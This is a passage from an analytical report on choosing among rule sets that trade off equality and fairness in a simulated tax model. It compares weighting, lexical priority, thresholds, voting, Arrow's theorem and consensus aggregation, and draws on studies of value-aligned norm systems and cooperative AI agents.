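This flaw probably didn't affect which rule set won the search. The product set scores 0.71 and 0.88, and when both measures are positive, raising either one raises their product. The flaw could have misdirected the search earlier, while many candidates still had negative fairness. It would matter most for problems where no rule set scores above zero on both values, because the winner might then be dominated.

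The simplest fix is to count each score from -1, the lowest possible, so that neither factor can be negative. In the tax model, this means multiplying 1 minus the Gini index by the share of evaders in the poorest group. With the published averages, the result is 0.80 for the product set, 0.77 for the fairness set, 0.76 for the maximin set, 0.35 for the equality set and 0.14 for the baseline (own arithmetic). The baseline is now last, as it should be, but the ranking still depends on the reference point, because the fairness set is now ahead of the maximin set and their order is reversed when scores are counted as gains over the baseline.

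### Agents that balance interests in different ways

Two officials who both want a balanced tax code could therefore disagree. One might multiply the gains and choose the product set, while the other compares shares and chooses the maximin set. If each acts on their own criterion, the resulting tax code may be worse by both criteria.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using artificial agents that balance the interests of two players. Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers, and get nothing if they choose differently.

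| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow the same coin toss (average payoffs) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Adding the payoffs favours Bach, maximin favours Stravinsky, and the Nash product favours the coin toss. Dividing the possible gain equally also favours the coin toss, since each player then averages 75% of their best payoff (own arithmetic). All three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and each is supported by a respectable principle.

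The experiments used agents trained separately, as two companies' negotiating systems might be. Some agents learned to maximise the total payoff, while others learned to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. The agents also learned to punish an opponent that seemed to be cheating. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games with several defensible ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse when they shared a criterion and much worse when they didn't.

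In one of these games, two players move around a grid and can collect certain coins only by moving onto them together. Doing this gives the highest total but benefits one player more. Each player can also collect coins of their own colour without the other's help. An agent that dislikes inequality thinks the disadvantaged player should sometimes collect these coins, but an agent that maximises the total may treat this as cheating and punish it. Scores run from 0, when cooperation fails, to 1, when the result is the best possible by at least one of the two criteria. Pairs with the same criterion scored 0.82 or 0.95, while pairs with different criteria scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which criterion. The difference between those last two scores may be because the disadvantaged player takes coins that the other considers off limits in only one of the two pairings.

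Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept both criteria. When such an agent detects that its opponent is using a different criterion, it picks again from the criteria it accepts instead of punishing. Replacing one agent in the worst pair with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. In the pair that already scored 0.92, the same change either raised the score to 0.95 or lowered it to 0.85.

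Flexibility also has a disadvantage. If one player in the concert game accepts either composer and the other insists on Stravinsky, they will go to the Stravinsky concert. A player who expects this has a reason to be stubborn, but if both are stubborn, neither gets anything.

The experiments simplify the problem in ways that probably make agreement easier. Each agent knows the other's payoffs, and the researchers supplied the list of criteria and the procedure for switching between them. They also discarded some runs of the concert game in which agents trained to maximise the total had learned the equal outcome instead. They suggest future work on agents that could discuss the axioms behind criteria such as Nash's and choose a criterion together.

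## Can a priority order or minimum thresholds settle the conflict?

A designer can rank the values by importance instead of combining their scores. Under strict priority, also called lexical priority, the designer compares rule sets on the top-ranked value and uses the next value only to break ties. In the tax model, putting equality first selects the equality set, even though its fairness score is -0.28. Putting fairness first selects the fairness set. Neither order selects the product set or the maximin set.

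The winner is always Pareto-optimal if the designer keeps breaking ties until no values are left. A rule set that dominated the winner would have been ahead on the first value where the two differ, and so would have won instead.

### Ties that almost never happen

With finely graded scores, exact ties are so rare that the second value in a priority order hardly ever affects the choice. Suppose two rule sets have the same true fairness, 0.93, but one produces far more equality. If fairness ranks first and equality second, the more equal rule set should be chosen. But the designer sees only averages over 500 runs with ten evaders each, and if the evaders' outcomes are independent, the two averages will match exactly in about one comparison in fifty. Otherwise, sampling error determines which rule set scores higher on fairness, so the less equal one is chosen in almost half of all comparisons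 (own arithmetic).

The obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking go round in a circle. Suppose fairness comes first and any difference below 0.15 counts as a tie:

- The maximin set beats the product set, because they tie on fairness (0.74 and 0.88) and the maximin set has more equality.
- The product set beats the fairness set for the same reason.
- The fairness set beats the maximin set, because its lead of 0.19 on fairness is too large to count as a tie.

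Sorting the scores into fixed bands prevents circular rankings, but the result depends on where the boundaries are. If one band runs from 0.85 to 0.95, the product and fairness sets tie on fairness, so the product set wins. If there is a boundary at 0.90 instead, the fairness set wins.

### Why no weighting reproduces strict priority

A weighted sum can rank the five rule sets in the same order as a strict priority does. The Section 6 weights that made the fairness set win give the same ranking as putting fairness first, and the weights that made the equality set win give the same ranking as putting equality first (own arithmetic).

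No weight reproduces a fairness-first order for every possible pair of scores, though. If equality has a hundredth of the weight of fairness, a gain of 1 in equality outweighs a loss of 0.005 in fairness, which a fairness-first order would never allow. A smaller weight on equality fails in the same way when the loss in fairness is smaller.

More complicated formulas also fail to reproduce the fairness-first order. Suppose a formula gave each pair of scores a number, and the numbers followed that order. At each level of fairness, the numbers for an equality of 0 and an equality of 1 would be the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contained. But there are not enough fractions for this, because all the fractions can be arranged in one endless list and the levels on a continuous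 scale cannot.

### The case for priority from liberty and rights

The best-known defence of strict priority comes from Rawls, who ranks basic liberties above economic advantages. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* lists among these liberties the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, and freedom of thought and conscience. It quotes his rule that "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". A limit on a liberty must strengthen the total system of liberties that everyone shares, and an unequal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it. The rule forbids a law that lets people give up their vote for money, even if the trade makes them richer.

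Under a weighted sum of values, some economic gain is large enough to justify taking the vote away from a minority, provided economic gains have no upper limit. People who think no gain could justify this are rejecting every weighting, not just those that give liberty too little weight.

Liberties also suit strict priority because a society can satisfy many of them completely. Two constitutions can both give every adult the vote, and the choice between them can then depend on their economic effects. Such ties are much rarer with the fairness score in the tax model, because one rule set can nearly always score slightly higher than another.

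Another defence treats rights as constraints on what anyone may do, not as goals to promote. Someone whose goal is to minimise wrongful convictions might frame one innocent person to prevent two others. A constraint against framing people forbids this. A designer who accepts such a constraint excludes some rule sets before comparing the scores of the rest.

Neither defence supports putting equality or fairness first in the tax model, because a low Gini index is not a basic liberty and nobody has a right to have evaders end up in the poorest group.

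The main objection to strict priority is that it accepts any loss in a lower value for the smallest gain in a higher one. For example, if fairness comes first, a rule set with a fairness of 0.94 and an equality of -0.90 ranks above the fairness set, even though on average it puts only 0.05 more evaders in the poorest group and raises the Gini index from 0.20 to 0.95 (own arithmetic). Strict priority for liberties faces the same objection, since a trivial extension of freedom of assembly would justify any amount of poverty. A defender can reply that only the most important liberties have priority, and only in societies that can already meet basic needs. This is reasonable, but deciding where the priority stops requires weighing liberty against other values.

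### Setting a minimum and maximising the rest

A threshold limits how much priority a value gets. The designer sets a minimum score for some values, then chooses the qualifying rule set that scores highest on another. The table shows which of the four optimised rule sets has the most equality at each minimum level of fairness.

| Minimum fairness | Choice | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| -0.28 or lower | Equality set | 0.95 |
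| Above -0.28, up to 0.74 | Maximin set | 0.74 |
| Above 0.74, up to 0.88 | Product set | 0.71 |
| Above 0.88, up to 0.93 | Fairness set | 0.60 |
| Above 0.93 | None qualifies | |

A minimum fairness of 0.5 therefore selects the maximin set, and a minimum of 0.8 selects the product set. The designer never states an exchange rate, but the choice of threshold determines how fairness is traded against equality, as a weight would. No gain in equality can make up for fairness below the threshold, and extra fairness above it has no effect on the choice.

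Thresholds and weights can favour different options. The maximin set wins a weighted sum only if the weight is in a very narrow range, but with a threshold it wins for any minimum between -0.28 and 0.74. The altered maximin set from Section 6, with a fairness of 0.73, never wins a weighted sum, but a minimum of 0.5 would select it. A designer can make any Pareto-optimal option win by setting the minimum on every other value at that option's own score. So a designer who uses a threshold to justify a choice also needs to justify the threshold.

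*A new approach to the theory of optimal income tax* (2024) illustrates the same dependence in a simple economic model. People choose how much to work, keep a fixed share of what they earn and receive an equal payment funded by the taxes. As the share they keep rises, their average utility rises, but so does the spread in utility between them. The best share ranges from none to all of their earnings, depending on one parameter that the public authorities must supply.

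Suppose the authorities limit the spread, measured by the standard deviation, to half of what it would be without taxes. The best tax rate is then 29%, and average utility is 91% of its maximum. If they limit the spread to a quarter, the best rate is 50% and average utility falls to 75% of its maximum (own arithmetic from the model's formulas). The authorities can use the model to calculate how much average utility is lost under each limit, but they still have to decide how much loss to accept.

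### Which thresholds have grounds of their own?

A threshold is easiest to defend when the reason for it doesn't depend on which option it selects. The reason may be a law, such as a constitution that guarantees everyone a minimum income or a treaty that prohibits certain punishments. It may also be a fact, such as how much food a person needs or how much of a pollutant people can tolerate without harm.

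The fairness minimums of 0.5 and 0.8 have no such basis. They require an average of 7.5 and 9 of the ten evaders to end in the poorest group (own arithmetic), and it's hard to see why either number should be special. A better candidate is -0.6, the score when evaders are as likely as anyone else to end in that group. Someone might argue that a tax code is unacceptable if evaders are less likely than others to end there. All four optimised sets meet this minimum, so the equality set would win.

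A legal minimum has authority, but it may itself be a compromise between the conflicting values. A legislature that can change the law can't justify a threshold just by pointing out that the law contains it. Officials who have to follow the law, however, can choose only among rules that meet the threshold.

The designer also has to decide whether the threshold applies to the average or to every outcome. A rule set that scores 1 for fairness in three quarters of its runs and -1 in the rest averages 0.5. It would meet a minimum average of 0.5, even though the poorest group would have no evaders in a quarter of the runs. When the threshold protects a right, it makes more sense to require nearly every run to meet it. Options that score very close to a threshold also need more simulation, since sampling error could otherwise determine whether they qualify.

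### When nothing qualifies, or several options tie

If the designer requires a fairness of 0.95, none of the four optimised rule sets qualifies, though a further search might find one that does. If the search fails, refusing to choose leaves the baseline in force, and its fairness of -0.59 is far below the threshold. Choosing the fairness set, which comes closest, puts fairness first again.

When each rule set misses one of two minimums, the designer has to compare the shortfalls. Suppose the minimums are 0.70 for equality and 0.90 for fairness. The product set misses the fairness minimum by 0.02, and the fairness set misses the equality minimum by 0.10. Preferring the product set because 0.02 is smaller assumes that a shortfall of a given size matters equally for both values. A designer who regards the fairness minimum as a legal duty and the equality minimum as an aspiration should choose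 the fairness set. It is therefore sensible to decide before the search which minimum to relax if both can't be met.

When some options meet the minimums, any option with the highest score on the remaining value is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, because an option better on every value would also have met the minimums and scored higher. But a dominated option can tie for the highest score. Suppose the menu includes the rule set from Section 1 with an equality of 0.71 and a fairness of 0.80. If the minimum fairness is 0.80, this set ties with the product set on equality, although the product set dominates it. Choosing the tied option with the higher fairness solves the problem.

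Setting a minimum for every value and accepting any set that meets them all is less safe. With minimums of 0.70, the designer could choose the 0.70 set from Section 2, even though the maximin and product sets dominate it.

### Ranking norms without numerical weights

Strict priority is more practical when the designer counts norms instead of comparing finely graded scores, because counts often tie. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) uses this approach to turn a ranking of values into a ranking of norm sets. The decision-maker ranks the values, with ties allowed, and says which values each norm promotes.

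Their version of the airport example has seven candidate norms. Free crossing promotes free movement and is incompatible with the other six, which promote safety. These six require travellers to show an identity card, show a passport, pass a security check, or fill in a customs form. The identity card and passport are substitutes. The customs form norm has three versions, which apply to everyone, foreigners only or locals only, and the authority can adopt only one of them.

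If free movement ranks above safety, the method works as follows:

1. Replace each value with the set of norms that promote it. The set containing only free crossing now ranks above the set of six safety norms.
2. Rank the individual norms by how often each appears in the top-ranked sets, then in the next, and so on. Free crossing appears once in the top set and the safety norms don't, so it ranks above all six, which tie with one another. This step uses an existing method called lex-cel.
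3. Rank every possible combination of norms by how many top-ranked norms it contains, and break ties by counting the norms at the next level. Free crossing alone has counts of (1, 0), while a passport, a security check and a form have (0, 3), so free crossing ranks higher.
4. Choose the highest-ranked combination without incompatible or redundant norms. Free crossing with an identity card and a security check would rank higher still, at (1, 2), but these norms are incompatible, so free crossing alone wins.

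For the case where safety ranks first, Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions. Each has a security check, a customs form for everyone and one of the two documents. By their counting rule, there should be six solutions, because a form for only foreigners or only locals also counts as one norm (our calculation). The method can't account for the possibility that a form for everyone might do more for safety.

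Their computer program does use numbers, giving free crossing 7 points and each safety norm 1, so that one norm at the top outweighs all six below it. As with the value weights in Section 5, each norm gets one more point than all the lower-ranked norms together. They prove that this always gives the same ranking as the counting method. The weights can reproduce strict priority here because nobody can adopt a fraction of a norm, so the smallest possible lead at any level is one whole norm.

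Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, prefer a priority order partly because adding numerical degrees of support can let many mediocre norms outweigh a useful one. For example, if free movement has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, three safety norms would beat free crossing, which they consider contrary to the stated preference for free movement. But an authority can rank free movement above safety without believing that it outweighs any number of safety measures. If the authority would give up free crossing for three effective safety measures but not for one, it can't express this with a priority order.

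The method also relies on several other assumptions:

- The decision-maker can rank all the values, which is the very question people may disagree about.
- Every candidate norm is beneficial, so adding a compatible one always improves the set. If free movement and safety rank equally, the safety norms win by three to one simply because the list contains more compatible safety norms.
- A norm either promotes a value or does not. The method doesn't count harm, so free crossing gets no penalty for making the border less safe.
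- Norms contribute separately, which fails for detection and fines in the tax model.

The method may not give the top value priority when one norm promotes several values. Suppose safety ranks above punctuality, norm A promotes both, and norms B and C promote only safety. A ranks above B and C because it also promotes punctuality. The set containing only A therefore ranks above the set containing B and C, even though the second set has two norms that promote safety and the first has only one (own arithmetic). This problem doesn't arise in the airport example because each norm there promotes only one value.

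Serramia Amoros later extended the method to cover harm and different strengths of support. The decision-maker labels each norm's effect on each value, for instance from strong promotion to strong demotion. At each level of the value ranking, the method compares the strongest effects first, subtracting the number of demotions from the number of promotions. A norm that strongly demotes the top value therefore ranks below one that has no effect on it, however much the first norm promotes other values. The decision-maker doesn't have to decide how many weak effects equal a strong one, because no number of weak effects can outweigh it.

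## Can a decision-maker or a vote choose among the remaining rule sets?

A designer who adds scores, ranks the values or sets minimums has to say how the values compare. An analyst could avoid this by computing the Pareto set and letting the people in charge choose from it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose this for organisations such as fire departments, assuming only that a higher score on any value is better (see Section 2).

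Their method has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the possible situations and actions, and scores each action on each value.
2. An algorithm computes the alignment scores of every Pareto-optimal protocol.
3. The decision-makers pick the combination of scores they like best.
4. A second algorithm works backwards from those scores to the protocol that produces them.

In the paper's example, a firefighter faces a moderate fire with four people to rescue, poor visibility and equipment that isn't ready. The two values are professionalism (following the organisation's rules and principles) and proximity (understanding how the incident affects the community). Stopping to assess and plan scores 1 for professionalism but -0.5 for proximity, because it delays the rescue. Evacuating someone scores 1 for proximity. Early actions count more than later ones in a protocol's total score.

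The algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols. To illustrate the third step, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suppose that the decision-maker picks the one with the highest proximity score, which scores 0.74 for proximity and 0.48 for professionalism. By comparison, a cautious protocol of planning first, putting out the fire next and evacuating people last scores 0.12 for proximity and 0.83 for professionalism.

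### What could justify the pick?

Pareto optimality can't justify this choice, because the other 49 protocols are Pareto optimal too. Choosing the protocol with the most proximity gives proximity strict priority, and the example includes no reason to do that. Compared with the cautious protocol, the chosen one gains 0.62 of proximity and loses 0.35 of professionalism, so it is better only if a point of proximity is worth at least 0.56 points of professionalism (this report's calculation). A fire chief defending the choice would need to explain why proximity is worth that much.

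Another problem is that the decision-makers choose from the scores alone and see the protocol only afterwards. The protocol in the example starts with an immediate evacuation, which under the scenario's rules injures the firefighter when visibility is poor and the equipment isn't ready. An injury doesn't directly lower either score unless it incapacitates the firefighter, so a chief looking at 0.48 and 0.74 couldn't tell about the injury risk. It would be safer to recover the protocols for a shortlist of scores and read them before choosing.

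Leaving the choice to a decision-maker has advantages. People often find it easier to choose between concrete options than to state weights in advance, and a chief may know things that the scores leave out. But an official could also choose a protocol for a bad reason, such as avoiding blame, and present it as the result of an objective analysis. Asking for written reasons makes this harder, because others can check whether the official applies the same reasons to the next case.

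### A vote that ignores the values

Riad and colleagues let simulated citizens choose from the Pareto set that their algorithms found for the adapted tax model. Each of 200 citizens votes for one rule set, and the rule set with the most votes wins.

The citizens vote based on norm parameters rather than on equality or fairness. Each picks one parameter at random, such as the fine or the tax rate for their own wealth group. They give it most of the weight (0.8, for example), split the rest among the other parameters, and vote for the rule set with the highest weighted total. Under this procedure as described, a citizen who picks the tax rate votes for a high tax on their own group.

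A larger version of the experiment has five values, one of which is the poorest group's wish to pay a low tax rate. The winning rule set taxes that group at 71%, the highest rate of the five groups, and scores only 0.29 on the group's value.

For equality and fairness alone, Riad and colleagues report two chosen rule sets. One scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, beating the maximin set's 0.74 on both, but these two sets probably didn't come from the same menu. The published detection rate is 92%, although Riad and colleagues repeat the original model's limit of 50%. The shares of the common fund add up to about 276% instead of 100%. Their program may rescale these numbers before using them, but they don't say so. If it doesn't, the government pays out almost three times what the fund contains, which the original model doesn't allow. The near-perfect solution from Section 1 would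 also dominate this rule set if both were on the same menu.

### What a vote on equality and fairness would choose

Suppose instead that each citizen treats a point of equality as worth a constant number of points of fairness, w, as in Section 6, and votes on two rule sets at a time. For any two of the four optimised sets, citizens whose w is above a threshold vote for the more equal set, and those below it vote for the fairer one. The citizen with the median w is always on the winning side, so that citizen's favourite beats every other set. The product set therefore wins if the median is between 0.45 and 4.67, even if many citizens hold extreme views.

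Counting only first choices, as Riad and colleagues do, can give a different result. Suppose five citizens have a w of 0.3, 0.3, 1, 6 and 6. The fairness set and the equality set each get two votes, and the product set gets one. But in a pairwise vote, the product set would beat each of the other three sets by three votes to two (own arithmetic). Even if the citizens agree on all the scores, the tax code they get can depend on how the government counts their votes.

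### Treating the values as voters

A designer could also rank the rule sets by each value and treat each ranking as a ballot, without asking citizens. Here are three invented rule sets, each scored on three values.

| Rule set | Equality | Fairness | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

B beats A on two of the three values, A beats C on two, and C beats B on two. Ranking the rule sets by a majority of values therefore produces a cycle.

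The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He and Hervé Raynaud later applied this kind of analysis to criteria in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986). His theorem applies when there are at least three options, and if we replace people with values, its conditions are much like those in Section 4. The method must work however the values rank the options, rank an option above any that scores lower on every value, and compare two options using only how each value ranks those two. It must also produce a complete and fully transitive ranking.

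Under every such method, an option that scores higher on one particular value always ranks higher overall, whatever its other scores. The two rules in Section 4 avoid this only because one leaves some pairs unranked and the other allows ties that aren't transitive.

An example with two values shows why. Suppose a method ranks the product set (0.71, 0.88) and the maximin set (0.74, 0.74) equally, and we then add a rule set that scores 0.73 on both values.

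1. The maximin set is better than the new set on both values, so the method ranks it higher.
2. The product set ties with the maximin set, so the method must also rank the product set above the new set.
3. Only fairness favours the product set over the new set, so fairness has prevailed over equality.
4. By the lemma in Section 4, a value that can prevail alone in one conflict can prevail in all of them. Fairness must therefore put the product set above the maximin set, which contradicts the tie.

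The method can't call such a conflict a tie, so one value has to prevail in it, and therefore in every other conflict.

Arrow also required that there be no dictator, which is why his result is usually called an impossibility theorem. This requirement is less compelling for values than for people, because giving one value priority doesn't wrong the others. Section 8 discussed a serious case for putting basic liberties first, though not for putting equality or fairness first.

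The requirement that a method work for every possible set of rankings also seems less important, because a designer can first measure how the available rule sets score. But a designer who chooses the method after seeing the scores can pick one that makes a favoured rule set win.

The condition that only the order of two options matters is the least plausible of Arrow's conditions when applied to values. It has a practical defence when people vote, because they can exaggerate how strongly they feel and this is hard to check. That defence doesn't apply to a measure such as a Gini index, and the table already gives the sizes of the differences. B is ahead of A by 0.10 on fairness and 0.10 on thrift but behind by 0.60 on equality. If those numbers are comparable, A ranks first whether the designer uses the sum of the scores, their product or the lowest score. The designer can therefore avoid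 Arrow's theorem by justifying the comparison of scores across values, though as Section 6 explained, putting every score on a scale from -1 to 1 isn't enough to justify it.

### Combining what different people value

If people disagree about how important the values are, the designer can look for a consensus before ranking any rule sets. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, define the consensus as the position with the smallest distance from everyone's views. On a single question, with views x₁ to xₙ and equal influence for everyone, it is the number c that minimises:

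|x₁ - c|^p + |x₂ - c|^p + ... + |xₙ - c|^p

The setting p controls how much large disagreements count. With p = 1, c is the median view, and with p = 2, it is the mean. As p goes to infinity, c approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme views. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and p = infinity egalitarian, because it minimises the largest disagreement anyone has with the consensus. Both names refer to distance from the consensus, not to how well off people would be under the resulting rules.

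*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices. The researchers used both to estimate how each of 795 participants ranked five values. The table shows each value's consensus position, with 1 as the most important.

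| Setting | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| p = 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| p = 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| p = infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian setting puts all five values in third place, presumably because, among so many participants, every value had someone who ranked it first and someone who ranked it last. The midpoint of those two ranks is 3, however everyone else ranked the value.

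The researchers also combined the participants' views about which values are relevant to which policies. With p = 1, the consensus is that no value is relevant to any policy, because no link was supported by most participants. The most popular link, between leadership and letting the municipality take the lead, had 45% support. With p = infinity, every link scores one half. Neither consensus helps choose a policy. The points that participants gave to the policies are more informative. Letting the municipality take the lead received an average of 29 points, and the runner-up, which was to leave the work to residents, received 22.

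The same paper combines survey data from 34 European countries on religiosity and permissiveness, and here changing p reverses the result. When each country's influence depends on its population, permissiveness leads by 0.556 to 0.444 with p = 1, but religiosity leads by 0.521 to 0.479 with p = 3. With p = infinity, religiosity gets 0.58, the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22 (own arithmetic), so the other 32 countries don't affect this figure.

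Even switching from the median (p = 1) to the mean (p = 2) can change whether a rule is approved. If we weight the judgements of parenthood by homosexual couples as in Section 5, the total falls from 0.11 to -0.03 (our own arithmetic), so approval becomes slight disapproval.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p before choosing a setting. The plot shows the consequences of each setting, but somebody still has to choose one. A citizen who knows that p = 1 favours permissiveness and p = 3 favours religiosity will probably argue for the setting that produces the result they prefer.

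### A separate policy for each group

A single consensus can also misrepresent many of the people it covers. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) studied 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. They explained the choices by three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single weighting for everyone put almost all the weight on comfort and matched 80.7% of the choices. Dividing the travellers into three groups, each with its own weighting, raised this to 84.5%. About 262 travellers mostly wanted comfort, 88 to save time and 38 to save money. The algorithm wasn't given the reasons for the trips, yet 23% of the time-saving group were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers.

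The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement. Using more groups fits the choices better but makes the groups more alike. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own measure of this trade-off, but the researchers preferred three because two hardly improved on a single weighting.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) go further in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* by training an approximately Pareto-optimal policy for each group of agents with similar priorities. Agents compare pairs of possible courses of action, both overall and on each value, and the algorithm uses these comparisons to form the groups.

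One test of the algorithm used 15 simulated agents in an adapted version of the firefighter scenario, with three agents for each of five weightings of professionalism and proximity. The algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five groups in the other two. It matched 97% of the agents' overall comparisons, against 92% for an existing method. Another test used a driving scenario with 28 agents and 14 weightings. There the algorithm found four to six groups and matched 91% of the comparisons, against 89% for the existing method.

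Both the algorithm and the simulated agents rank options by weighted sums, so the tests don't show how well the algorithm would represent people who rank them differently. Using weighted sums also limits the policies on offer, because they can't reach every compromise, as Section 6 explained. Fifty evenly spaced weightings led to only five Pareto-optimal policies in the adapted scenario, whereas Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found 50 protocols in the original, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

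Separate policies suit train travellers, because one person can take the fast train while another takes the cheap one, but they don't work when everybody has to live under the same rules. Firefighters at one fire can't follow two conflicting plans, and a tax code would be useless if it let people choose whether evasion mattered. The groups can still help a designer see how many different positions a shared set of rules has to accommodate.

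### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

People may find it easier to agree on shared rules before they know how those rules will affect them. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which distinguishes choosing rules from making decisions under them. Someone voting on this year's budget usually knows whether they will gain from it, but someone choosing a constitution can't predict which side they will be on in decades of future disputes. That uncertainty gives them a selfish reason to want rules that are acceptable from any position. Buchanan and Tullock therefore think unanimous agreement is much more realistic when people are choosing rules than when they are making decisions under them.

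People could unanimously agree to make later decisions by majority vote. Requiring more people to agree makes it less likely that others will impose a loss on any one person, but it also makes decisions harder to reach. A person choosing the rules would look for the required majority that minimizes the combined burden of these two problems. That majority might be larger for decisions that could do serious harm, such as confiscating property.

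For example, suppose one tax code leaves half the population with a wealth of 80 and the other half with 20, while another leaves everyone with 48. People who know they would get 80 will vote for the first. If nobody knows their place, the first code offers an average of 50 with a large risk, and the second offers 48 for certain. Most people would probably take the 48, though someone who likes risk might not. Uncertainty about their place removes the conflict of interest, but people can still disagree because they differ in their attitudes to risk.

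Asking people to choose as if they might end up in any wealth group does much less to resolve disagreements about values than conflicts of self-interest. Suppose one citizen supports the equality set because it leaves people with nearly the same wealth, and another supports the product set because it keeps most evaders at the bottom. Neither may be arguing from self-interest, in which case not knowing their future wealth gives them no reason to change their minds about equality or fairness. It would only expose people whose supposed principles depended on what they expected to gain.

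Asking the two citizens to imagine not knowing which values they will hold may not settle their disagreement, because someone convinced that evasion is wrong has little reason to make allowances for a future self who doesn't care about it. They might still agree on a procedure for deciding, even while disagreeing about which rule set is better. Since neither knows who will be in the majority in twenty years, both could accept that a majority may change the tax code but may not take away the minority's right to vote.

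### A fair procedure can still choose the wrong rules

A procedure is legitimate if it gives people a reason to accept its result even when they think the result is mistaken. Rawls contrasts a fair gamble with a criminal trial. Any distribution of money that results from a fair gamble is fair, because nothing else determines who should have won. But a perfectly fair trial can convict an innocent person, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the trial.

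A vote on tax codes could resemble either of these, depending on how the dispute in Section 4 is resolved. If the product set is better than the maximin set, a fair vote can still choose the wrong one. If neither is better, there is no correct answer, and fairness may be all that anyone can ask of the vote.

When there is a correct answer, votes can also be evidence about what it is. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group of moderately reliable voters can be much more reliable than any of its members. If 101 people each have an independent 55% chance of identifying the better of two rule sets, the majority will be right about 84% of the time (own arithmetic). The calculation doesn't apply when people rely on the same misleading newspaper, because their mistakes aren't independent, or when they vote for whatever benefits them instead of the rule set they think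 is better.

An illegitimate procedure can also choose well. Citizens had no reason to accept the result of the simulated vote on norm parameters, because their ballots were unrelated to what they valued, yet the winning rule set scored well on both equality and fairness. A well-run referendum could still choose the equality set, under which evaders often become the richest people in the society. The losing side would then have a reason to pay the new taxes, but could reasonably keep arguing that the tax code is unfair.
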